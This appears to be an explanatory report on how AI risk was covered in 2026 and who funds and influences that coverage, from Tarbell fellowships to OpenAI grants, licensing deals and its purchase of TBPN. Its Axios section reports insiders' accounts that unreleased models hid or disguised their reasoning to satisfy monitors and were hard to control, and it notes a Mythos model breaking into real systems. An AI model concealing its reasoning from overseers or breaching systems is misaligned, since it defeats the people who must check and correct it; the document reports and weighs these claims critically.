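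Critics suspect that such warnings are marketing. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful may attract investors, and it may get regulations that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable for an official statement, but it fits Coxon badly. He left after four months, before any of his Anthropic shares had vested, so he could not profit from a higher valuation. The headline of Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) slightly overstated his sacrifice, because employees owned no shares until they had stayed six months. Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, which gave him a possible reason to attack Anthropic but not to attack both companies.

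Short accounts of the resignation could easily miss Coxon's objection, and readers might then conclude that Anthropic could fix the problem by hiring better managers. In a passage quoted by CTech, he said that Anthropic understood the stakes but was "locked in a race to get there first". He told the Journal that the company's safety efforts were sincere, but that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

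### What insiders told Axios in November

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, some of them outside the companies. They said these models had been difficult, "if not impossible", to control in internal tests. The most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

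Other outlets repeated the story within hours, including Raw Story in *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026), TMZ in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026) and PJ Media in *AI Companies Are Building Models They Barely Understand and Can't Control* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, also wrote about it in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026). Small changes in wording made the danger seem better established than Mills had made it seem.

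| What Mills reported | How it was retold |
|---|---|
| The companies have "struggled" to make the models safe enough to release | They have been "unable to do so" (TMZ) |
| Models show less of their reasoning and sometimes disguise it | It is "impossible to know" what the AI is thinking (TMZ) |
| Insiders say that control is difficult, if not impossible, in tests | Companies "Can't Control" their models (PJ Media) |
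| More than two dozen sources, inside and outside the companies | "Dozens of employees" (Marcus) |
| Many employees doubt that release would be safe | Staff are "secretly terrified" (Raw Story) |

Axios was also partly at fault. One version of its headline called the models "too powerful to ever release", although the article said that some insiders thought the problem was fixable. The researcher Mills quoted said that if companies make models that are smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Mills noted that the internal models had not yet reached that point, but readers who saw the quotation under a present-tense headline could easily have missed that it was about future models.

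The article has gaps that may have been unavoidable given its sources. It does not say how many employees "many" means, how often models disguised their reasoning or what the test results were. Readers also know nothing about individual sources' interests. Some may own shares, which would give them a reason to keep quiet about problems that could delay products. Others may have lost an internal argument and hoped that publicity would reopen it.

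In the replies Mills quoted, neither company denied that staff were worried. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic's point about internal models makes the distinction between testing and use less clear, because staff may rely on an unreleased model every day for coding and research. Such a model can do damage without ever reaching a customer.

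Public evidence supports the general direction of the story. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model over safety concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On November 18 it said it had temporarily stopped training some systems and delayed another model to bring it up to its internal safety standards, Inc. Russia reported. Competing companies seldom accept delays without a reason. But none of this shows that any model is impossible to control, and Inc. Russia said outsiders could not yet assess the scale of the threat.

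Companies may also keep a model internal because it is experimental or too expensive to run, rather than because they are afraid to release it. In August, after Anthropic disclosed a stronger internal system called Model 2, it told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not plan to sell (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)).

Mills had good evidence that serious concern was widespread among people who knew about the models, which was important news, but much weaker evidence that they were right. Representative Greg Casar said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Testimony to Congress would let lawmakers ask how many models had misbehaved and how often, information missing from the article.

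### The case against "AI panic"

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that reporters have not looked closely enough at the people who warn about AI. She says many warnings of extinction come from two overlapping movements. Rationalists try to improve how people reason, and effective altruists try to direct money to where it does the most good. She adds that three donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, are responsible for hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI, and that news stories rarely mention them.

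Her argument is strongest when applied to counting sources. A reporter might quote a think tank, a campaign group and an academic centre, and believe that three independent experts agree. If the same donor funds all three and their staff learned the argument from the same writers, their agreement is much weaker evidence, and readers deserve to know about those ties.

Newsrooms also have a reason not to scrutinize warnings about AI too closely, since alarming stories can draw more readers. Freethink quotes a Guardian writer who said that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to say who is giving a warning, what ideas influenced it and who pays for that person's work, but she does not ask them to denounce every warning.

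Critics can also point to false alarms. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to spread misinformation. That concern turned out to be overblown, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*.

One reply is that playing down a real danger is also an error, and possibly a more harmful one. A donor's influence is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. The break-in at Hugging Face was real, whatever philosophy the people warning about AI share. Many of the loudest warnings in 2026 also came from staff at AI companies, who stood to lose money if development slowed. Weiss-Blatt could answer that the same ideas have spread inside the companies, and she quotes a prominent rationalist who boasts of this. But shared ideas would not explain why OpenAI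 delayed a product.

Reporters who check the financial interests behind warnings about AI should also check those behind reassurances. Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, cites Brad Gerstner, an investor who praised Anthropic's cautious handling of its Mythos model as evidence that AI needs little regulation. Gerstner's firm has stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI worth billions of dollars. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, has called fears about AI a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Nvidia sells the hardware that AI companies need.

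One false alarm is also weak evidence that a warning was wrong. If someone warns of a 10 percent chance of harm, nothing should happen nine times out of ten, so it would take a long series of quiet outcomes to discredit such warnings. Even the article that called the GPT-2 fears overblown described Anthropic's case for withholding an early version of Mythos in April 2026 as credible. By the end of July, Anthropic had disclosed that a later Mythos model had broken into real systems. A reporter who had cited GPT-2 to dismiss the Mythos warning would have badly misled readers.

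Missing a real danger does more harm than raising a false alarm, but that does not justify exaggeration. Readers who have heard that every new model could end the world have little reason to listen when a company reports something new.

### Does talk of extinction distract people from other harms?

Another common complaint is that stories about extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on individual readers. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

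The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which already worried them much more. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, which assumes that people who worry more about one thing must worry less about another.

Newsrooms and governments do have fixed amounts of time and money, though, and the experiments did not test how they use them. An editor who assigns a reporter to superintelligence for a month has one fewer to cover biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, lists institutional agenda-setting, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators as questions that Hoes and Gilardi leave open.

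No one has shown that distraction happens at that level, either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the claim that talk of extinction fed a boom in AI investment that drew attention away from present problems. It argues that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. OpenAI's old exit agreements also discouraged former staff from criticising the company about any harm, present or future, which would make little sense if the company were using talk of future harms to hide present ones.

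The experiments can't show whether coverage is fear-mongering either. Headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it, but an accurate warning should do that too. Reading a few headlines in a survey may also affect people differently from following months of news. Hoes and Gilardi published their results in April 2025, more than a year before the break-ins gave readers something concrete to worry about.

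### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The most serious charge against alarming coverage is that it gets people hurt. Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. It bounced off, and nobody was injured. Four days earlier, The New Yorker had published its investigation of whether Altman could be trusted.

That afternoon Altman wrote on his blog that "words have power too" and mentioned "an incendiary article about me", in passages quoted by TheWrap. Someone had told him the day before the attack that the article had come at a time of great anxiety about AI and had made things more dangerous for him. He had dismissed this, but now thought he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". He did not say that the attacker had read the article, but he clearly suggested a connection. He later withdrew the word "incendiary".

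About an hour after the attack, police arrested a 20-year-old Texas man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to smash his way in with a chair. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had a manifesto warning of humanity's "extinction" at the hands of AI. Wright reports that Weiss-Blatt read the man's posts on Discord, a chat service, and concluded that rhetoric about existential risk had radicalised him over a long period.

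This evidence suggests that The New Yorker's article did not lead the man to violence. The article was mainly about Altman's honesty, while the manifesto was about extinction, and an article published that Monday cannot have started a process that took a long time. None of these accounts reports that the man had read it. He might have, and it might have influenced his choice of target or timing, but that is a guess.

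Others blamed people who warn about extinction. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that voicing such thoughts has consequences. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the attack the "logical outcome" of a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The manifesto makes blaming these warnings more plausible than blaming The New Yorker, but many people have read such warnings without attacking anyone.

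Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* replied that AI executives had raised the alarm themselves. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in 2023 he signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The column discloses that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic, but the quotations are accurate.

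Wright argues that writers are not morally responsible for violence they neither intended nor encouraged, but that it is still fair to ask whether some kinds of speech make violence more likely. He suspects that people also become desperate when they see rich companies blocking regulation. This explanation is as speculative as the others, because it depends on what one man was thinking.

The attack is weak evidence about whether the coverage was fear-mongering, because a violent person can act on an accurate article or ignore a wildly exaggerated one. Altman himself wrote in the same post that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

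## Who pays for reporting on AI, and does the money bias it?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to disclose who pays the people who warn about AI. Readers can fairly ask who pays the reporters, too. Large newsrooms still get most of their money from subscriptions and advertising, but philanthropists who worry about AI now pay some reporters' salaries, and OpenAI gives newsrooms grants and pays to use their articles. Several publishers are also suing OpenAI and could win a great deal of money from it.

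### Philanthropists who worry about AI

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit founded in 2022, pays journalists to work in other organisations' newsrooms. Its hosts have included Bloomberg, TIME, The Guardian and NBC News. Fellows train for ten weeks and then spend nine months with a host, according to the center's *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* (2025). Tarbell pays them $60,000 to $80,000, or $90,000 to $110,000 if they have at least five years of relevant experience. The program grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

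Tarbell also gives individual reporters $1,000 to $20,000 for original stories, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. In October 2026, Tarbell announced a much bigger program for whole newsrooms, worth at least $10 million by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the first two grants as $250,000 for NPR's Power and Influence team and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a new show that Casey Newton and Kevin Roose make in partnership with NPR. Tarbell's earlier grants totaled only about $400,000 over four years, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

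Most of Tarbell's own money comes from Coefficient Giving, a foundation set up to manage the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A database of AI safety grants, Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, lists $26.0 million from 11 funders since 2022, with 89 percent from Coefficient Giving. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave another 8 percent, and the Future of Life Institute gave $150,000, or less than 1 percent. Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the three donors Weiss-Blatt complained about, therefore account for nearly all of Tarbell's funding.

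The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism turns some money away. It refuses anonymous gifts of more than $10,000, and in September 2026 it returned $28,650 that it had raised through the fundraising platform Manifund, after Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud following the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. That was a small sum to give up, and refusing money from Coefficient Giving would be much harder.

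### Grants and licensing deals from OpenAI

Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of ProPublica, calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026), he counts $25 million in cash that the company has distributed to US newsrooms in the past few years, many times what Microsoft or Google gave. The count leaves out several large one-off gifts. Anthropic had given nothing comparable by October 2026.

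That is almost as much as Tarbell has ever raised, but Tarbell's money mostly pays for reporting on AI, whereas OpenAI's mostly helps newsrooms use it. Much of OpenAI's money passes through two intermediaries. In 2023 OpenAI promised the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit local newsrooms, $5 million in cash and up to $5 million in credits for its products. OpenAI added $5 million and $3 million in credits in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). Newsrooms used the first round for fundraising, translation and data analysis, among other things.

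The other intermediary is the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, which owns The Philadelphia Inquirer and helps newspapers adopt AI. In September 2026, OpenAI committed $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits to the institute (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). The Seattle Times planned to use its Lenfest grant to help sell advertising (Nieman Lab, 2024). The San Francisco Standard received $150,000 to build AI tools, on condition that it share what it learned with other newsrooms (Gazetteer SF, *San Francisco Standard is going 'AI-native'*). ProPublica is in the same program.

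In January 2025, OpenAI also agreed to fund four new local newsrooms at Axios, in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. Nieman Lab (2025) described this as the first time OpenAI had paid a newsroom directly. OpenAI went further by buying the talk show TBPN, which Semafor covered in *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026).

OpenAI's head of intellectual property, Tom Rubin, told Axios that the partnerships are not commercial and show that the technology can benefit society. Tofel thinks the company almost certainly sees them as marketing that gets newsrooms using its products and might soften demands for regulation. Both could be true, but the credits fit Tofel's explanation better because newsrooms can spend them only on OpenAI's products.

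Licensing deals, in which an AI company pays a publisher to use its articles, can be far larger. Publishers rarely disclose the terms, but The Contrarian's *When the Newsroom Becomes a Server Farm* puts OpenAI's contract with News Corp at up to $250 million over five years, and its contract with the German publisher Axel Springer at roughly $13 million a year for three years. The News Corp figure is better supported, because the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported a similar number when the companies announced the deal in 2024. The Journal also said that part of the payment would come as credits.

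If the full amount is spread evenly over the deal, News Corp will collect about as much every six months as OpenAI has given all US newsrooms in cash grants. But the deal would provide less than 1 percent of News Corp's revenue, which is more than $8 billion a year. It would make up a larger share of profit, because licensing old articles costs very little. A small newspaper that relied on a grant to pay two engineers could depend on OpenAI more than News Corp does.

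### Publishers that sue the companies they cover

The New York Times' reporters cover OpenAI and Microsoft while the newspaper sues both over copyright. Mother Jones has been doing the same since 2024, and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital are suing too. Mother Jones says that early lists of OpenAI's training data included tens of thousands of its stories, and that OpenAI neither asked permission nor offered to pay. OpenAI argues that this was fair use, which legally allows some copying without a licence. In September 2026 both sides asked the court to decide the case without a trial, and the Trump administration filed a brief supporting OpenAI.

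A publisher suing OpenAI has a financial reason to make the company look bad. Mother Jones's article about its lawsuit moves from copyright to the complaint that technology moguls are "building things they don't understand and can't control". Readers can see the financial interest there because the article is about the lawsuit. It would be much less obvious in an ordinary news story about a safety failure, which is why The Times routinely mentions its suit in articles about OpenAI.

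A lawsuit does not explain every harsh story, however. Mother Jones also criticized Anthropic's draft AI bill, although Anthropic is not a defendant in its case. Raw Story, AlterNet and The Intercept sued OpenAI in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *The Intercept charts a new legal strategy for digital publishers suing OpenAI* (2024). But a judge dismissed Raw Story's case later that year, so it had little left to gain from embarrassing OpenAI when it ran a headline in November 2026 saying that AI staff were "secretly terrified". A simpler explanation for the headline is that Raw Story wanted to attract readers.

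| Money | Known amount | What it pays for | Direction of any bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy through Tarbell | $26.0 million raised since 2022 | Reporters and reporting on AI | Towards stories about danger |
| OpenAI's grants | $25 million in cash | Mostly AI tools and training for newsrooms | In OpenAI's favour |
| Licensing deals | Up to $250 million over five years for News Corp | Use of articles | In the AI company's favour |
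| Copyright suits | Unknown until courts rule or the parties settle | Damages for past use | Against the company being sued |

### The NBC News case

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI began subpoenaing nonprofits that had criticised it. One was Encode, which had three full-time employees and had worked on California's AI safety law. OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*). Calvin accused the company of intimidation and said it was using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext (Fortune, 2025). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas routine fact-finding for the Musk case.

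NBC News published a story about OpenAI's legal tactics that October. Tani (2025) reports in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, an article for the news site Semafor, that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about how the story's author was paid, not about its facts. The author was a fellow of Tarbell, which had received money from the Future of Life Institute, one of the nonprofits in the story. NBC then quietly added a disclosure of the connection to NBC's story.

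Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Semafor that the center never directs coverage, assignments or angles. He said it was "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. Coefficient Giving said it is not involved in coverage decisions either. Its spokeswoman, Naina Bajekal, used to be executive editor of TIME, which has hosted four Tarbell fellows. OpenAI declined to comment.

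Tani took a position between the two. He wrote that Tarbell fellows had produced real scoops, some favourable to AI and some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI deserves tough scrutiny. But he thought editors should "think twice" about taking in journalists paid by an organisation with an ideological view of the story when few people trust the media. Semafor had itself hosted a fellow in 2025, but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. An expert on nonprofit media ethics declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

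OpenAI had a fair point about disclosure. The Future of Life Institute had an interest in how NBC told the story, and readers should have known from the start that the institute had helped fund the author's employer. But the complaint barely weakens the reporting. Other outlets covered the subpoenas independently, and Kwon defended the subpoenas without denying that OpenAI had sent them.

NBC's disclosure also concerned the Future of Life Institute, one of Tarbell's smaller funders. Coefficient Giving has given about 150 times as much, and Tani describes it as having ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, Dario Amodei's brother-in-law, co-founded it. Readers of a story that embarrassed OpenAI might have found that connection at least as relevant.

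### Do funders direct stories?

Neither Tani nor the Washington Examiner gives an example of Tarbell or a donor assigning, changing or killing a fellow's story. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media told Tani that those newsrooms' own editors supervise the fellows. According to Abu-Fadel, Roose said that Newton had worked with Tarbell before through the newsletter Platformer and that the center had not interfered. All of these people benefit from the arrangement, so their statements are only moderately good evidence. Still, OpenAI had good reason to point to interference if it knew of any.

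Tarbell's own publication, Transformer, offers a slightly better test. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has ties to Anthropic, so if those ties governed what Transformer printed, it should have been gentle with the company. But in October 2026 its editor, Shakeel Hashim, attacked Anthropic's draft bill as weak. That counts against the idea that the funding protects Anthropic. It does not show that Transformer would criticise its funders' beliefs, because people who worry about AI risk were among those most upset by the bill.

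The evidence about licensing is similar. The Contrarian argues that licensing deals make it dangerous for publishers to criticise the companies paying them, but it does not name a story that a deal softened or stopped. Some of the toughest reporting on OpenAI has come from publishers with deals. The Wall Street Journal revealed the debate over the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account and reconstructed the firing of the three safety researchers. The Financial Times published its story on OpenAI's shortened safety tests about a year after signing its agreement. Vox published its second story on the exit agreements one week before its parent company announced a deal with OpenAI, when the two companies must already have been negotiating.

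These examples show that a deal does not stop a newsroom from publishing damaging stories, but they don't reveal how many such stories it never assigned. An editor who wants a contract renewed might put a reporter on something else without anyone at OpenAI asking, and an outsider would find no evidence of it.

Axios' chief executive, Jim VandeHei, treats the OpenAI agreement as an ordinary sale. "If that payment feels like it's a fair transaction price, you say yes," he said in Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI*. A fair price would leave Axios owing OpenAI nothing for articles it has already licensed. But sellers usually hope for another contract, and money for new local newsrooms is harder to replace than a one-time payment for an archive.

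### Does the money change which subjects reporters cover?

Tarbell's funding almost certainly biases which AI subjects get covered, because that is the point of the program. The center says in its recruitment post that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals" and hold major AI labs accountable. Its grants prioritize subjects including accountability reporting on frontier AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, safety incidents, China, and AI's effects on jobs. The list also includes AI's "transformative potential", so the center is not asking only for bad news. But a newsroom that can't afford a new reporter on its own is more likely to hire one for a subject on that list.

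NBC, for example, announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow arrived, according to the Washington Examiner. Nobody has suggested that anyone lost a job because of the fellow. But when a newsroom shrinks and one beat has outside money, that beat takes up a larger share of what is left.

Research outside AI journalism points the same way. Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright interviewed journalists and foundation staff for *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (2019), a study of international nonprofit news. They found that foundations did not try to dictate content, but that their money encouraged longer stories in particular subject areas. The interviews cannot show how large this effect was.

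The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 Tarbell fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. But anyone who covers AI companies will write about those subjects fairly often, and the Examiner did not publish counts or compare the fellows with other reporters. Its finding is therefore weak evidence about whether the money affected their coverage.

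The Examiner's examples also don't fit its accusation very well. They include deepfakes, cheating, data centers' electricity use and chatbots that encourage self-harm. Many people who have never heard of effective altruism worry about these things. Human extinction is the worry that most distinguishes Tarbell's main funders from other donors.

A proper test would not be very difficult. Researchers could take the fellows' articles, along with articles by other AI reporters at the same outlets in the same months, and sort them into the risk categories that Allaham and colleagues used. If existential risk appeared in 20 percent of the fellows' articles and 8 percent of their colleagues', the program would probably be changing which risks get covered, although Tarbell might also attract people who already wanted to write about extinction. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed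 a place would help separate these two explanations.

Researchers could study how licensing deals affect coverage by comparing a publisher's reporting on OpenAI before and after it signed a deal with reporting over the same period at publishers that did not sign. They would have to count investigations separately, because a deal could keep a publisher from running an important investigation without changing the average tone of its coverage.

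OpenAI's newsroom grants are less likely to directly affect what AI stories cover, since they mostly pay for tools. Tofel worries that newsrooms will be tempted "not to bite the hand offering it". He trusts editors to remain independent because he has often seen them do so, but he wants newsrooms that take OpenAI's money to spend a comparable amount on holding AI companies accountable. That condition would be hard for a small local paper to meet, since it may not have anyone who covers technology.

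Tofel also warns newsrooms not to count on the money. Facebook funded news for years and then cut both its support and the amount of news its users saw. OpenAI could do the same and lose almost nothing. Tofel estimates that OpenAI's spending to influence one congressional primary in Manhattan in 2026 roughly matched what it had given newsrooms through Lenfest over several years.

### Would readers want to know?

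NBC evidently decided that its readers should know about the Future of Life Institute after OpenAI raised the matter. Tani argues that outside funding is risky when trust in the media is so low, but he cites no survey of how readers react to it. Disclosure might make people trust a newsroom more because it is being open, or trust the story less because they suspect a motive.

The second possibility gives editors a reason to keep quiet about the funding, since a company that can't refute a story can still complain about who paid for it. Hiding the connection makes this worse, because the company can then reveal it. NBC would have been in a stronger position if its story had included the disclosure from the first day.

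Not every article needs to disclose every tie. A Tarbell fellow's story about computer chips probably needs only a line on who pays the fellow, but a story in which a funder, its grantees or its rivals appear needs fuller disclosure. *Machine Gods* will often need it too, because it covers AI companies with Tarbell's money and Newton, the Platformer columnist, is engaged to an Anthropic employee.

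### Disclosure, firewalls and pooled funds

Disclosure is the easiest protection for readers to use, if it is specific. In its July 2026 story about OpenAI's grants, Axios said it had a licensing and technology agreement with the company, that OpenAI could use part of its archive, and that OpenAI was helping to fund its local expansion and providing AI tools. That disclosure is a good model, although it leaves out the amount. Tarbell publishes the names of donors who give more than $10,000, but it only asks its partner newsrooms to disclose their funding, according to Abu-Fadel.

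Tofel adds that newsrooms should disclose the original source of the money as well as the intermediary. Someone who reads that the Lenfest Institute paid for a newspaper's chatbot would not guess that the money came from OpenAI. Under the same rule, NBC would have had to disclose who funds Tarbell.

A firewall is a set of rules that separates the people who give or raise money from the people who choose stories. Tarbell says it has two, one between its donors and its own work and another between itself and the newsrooms it funds. Newsrooms can add their own. At Votebeat, a nonprofit that covers elections, reporters do not speak to funders, attend fundraising events or suggest possible donors, an editor told Columbia Journalism Review. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* forbids staff to own shares in the companies they cover and bars reporters from covering an AI company where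 their spouse works.

These rules can stop a donor from ordering a story, but readers have to trust that people follow them. They also come too late to affect the most important choices, because Tarbell decides that the subject will be AI and chooses who will cover it before a fellow reaches a newsroom. Tarbell says it selects for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideology. Transformer openly holds the view that there is a real chance AI will soon transform society and pose serious risks.

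Sharene Azmi of the Institute for Nonprofit News thinks the concern about donors is overblown, and told Columbia Journalism Review that people used to have the same worry about advertisers. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a newspaper with hundreds of advertisers can risk annoying one, and most of them sell things its reporters seldom investigate. Tarbell's funders care about the subject they are paying reporters to cover.

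Pooled funds deal with this problem by combining many donors' money and splitting it among many newsrooms. The Los Angeles Times' *As local news deserts grow, nonprofit invests nearly $600 million in journalism* (2026) describes one in Chicago that collected almost $1 million from 12 donors for immigration reporting and divided it among 12 organisations, including ProPublica. The fund's director, Tracy Baim, says pooling reassures foundations that fear being accused of influencing coverage. It should also reassure readers, since no newsroom depends on pleasing a single donor. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes another pool, Humanity AI, which supports journalism along with work on democracy, labour and education.

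A pooled fund still decides which subject gets the money, as the Chicago fund did with immigration. Pooling also works only if the donors give roughly equal amounts and want different things. Tofel worries less about rich individuals from the AI industry than about the companies, because he expects many of these individuals to donate, with varied motives. Tarbell has 11 funders, but if Coefficient Giving left, the other ten would have to give about nine times as much as they do now to replace its money.

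## How do AI companies influence what is written about them?

Grants and licensing deals reach only some newsrooms, but every reporter who covers AI needs information that the companies control. A company can decide who gets it first, on what terms, and how long reporters have to check it. It can also bypass reporters and publish its own account, and in 2026 OpenAI even bought a talk show.

### Access, embargoes and timing

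Exclusive interviews and office visits give reporters material their competitors lack, but a company can stop granting them if it dislikes the coverage. In 2019 OpenAI let Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review spend three days at its offices. Her profile, published in February 2020, described a secretive company that had drifted from its promises of openness. Hao says OpenAI then refused to talk to her for three years. She kept covering the company through people who didn't need its permission to speak, and later wrote a book about it. A reporter who has to write about OpenAI every week would find such a refusal much harder to work around, and might soften a story to avoid it.

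Companies can also present awkward news favorably by giving it to one outlet as an exclusive. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to hold back unsafe models, Jared Kaplan explained the decision to TIME, so readers learned of the change and the company's reasons together. A reporter with an exclusive can still call critics, but they may have only hours to respond to a decision the company has spent months preparing to defend.

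An embargo is an agreement not to publish before a set time. It can improve coverage by giving reporters a few days to read a long technical document properly and ask experts about it. OpenAI took away much of that benefit when it previewed its video generator, Sora, in February 2024. MIT Technology Review told its readers that OpenAI would share details only if the magazine waited until the announcement to consult outside experts. The magazine agreed and added experts' comments later, so its first readers had only the reporter's judgement of a few clips OpenAI had supplied. A reporter can refuse such terms, but then can't start work on the story until competitors publish theirs.

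OpenAI announced Sora on the same day that Google unveiled Gemini 1.5, a new version of its main model. Three months later, OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. Together, the two dates look deliberate, though either alone could have been a coincidence. OpenAI did not open Sora to the public until December, so it could have announced the model on almost any other day. This kind of timing works because newsrooms have few AI reporters, and editors usually assign them to whatever looks most spectacular.

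Timing also affects how well reporters can check a safety claim. Anthropic published the 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4 when it launched the model. A reporter who first sees a document that long on launch day will probably rely on the company's summary, or on the passage that other reporters are quoting.

Reporters who ask a company for comment may get an answer to a different question. After the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, the company replied that its evaluations had become more efficient. That may well be true, but the testers had complained that they lacked time to find dangers. Reporters print such replies out of fairness to the company, and readers can easily mistake them for denials. Kelsey Piper dealt with this by also printing the question, which was whether OpenAI's promise not to cancel equity was a change of policy. Readers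 could see that the company's reply, "This statement reflects reality," did not answer it.

### Publishing without the press

Companies can now reach a large audience without reporters, which technology executives call "going direct". Sam Altman answered The New Yorker's investigation on his own blog, and Dario Amodei sets out Anthropic's policies in long essays.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups, has been among the most eager to influence its press coverage. *The AI Sector's Crass Bid for Media Domination* (Futrelle, 2026) recounts how the firm courted reporters in the years after its founding in 2009, which helped it win a flattering New Yorker profile of its co-founder Marc Andreessen in 2015. The firm soured on the press after reporters began asking critical questions about it and about Zenefits, a start-up it had backed. It then hired journalists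 to run its own media operation.

In 2021 Andreessen Horowitz launched Future.com, an online magazine that was supposed to compete with The New York Times for entrepreneurs' announcements. It struggled to attract readers and closed in less than a year and a half. Bloomberg's Brad Stone had called it a "snooze fest", and Futrelle blames its relentlessly positive articles. The firm went back to publishing podcasts and posts on its own site, and now also offers a "new media" team to the start-ups it funds.

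### OpenAI buys a talk show

OpenAI gained an existing audience by buying TBPN, the Technology Business Programming Network, a live show about technology and business. It announced the acquisition on April 2, 2026. John Coogan and Jordi Hays had started the show in October 2024 as a weekly podcast called Technology Brothers, and by March 2025 they were streaming for three hours every weekday. Both come from start-ups rather than journalism, according to Michigan Public (2026), and they bang a giant gong to celebrate guests' funding rounds.

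Neither company disclosed the price OpenAI paid for the show. Fortune (2026) cited the Financial Times' figure of "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, while the Television Academy gave a reported $100 million to $125 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* cites a Wall Street Journal figure of about 70,000 viewers per episode across all platforms. The show's YouTube videos usually got far fewer views. Even at $100 million, OpenAI would have paid about $1,400 per viewer. Futrelle compares the deal with Jeff Bezos's 2013 purchase of The Washington Post for $250 million, which works out at about $560 per copy of the paper's weekday circulation.

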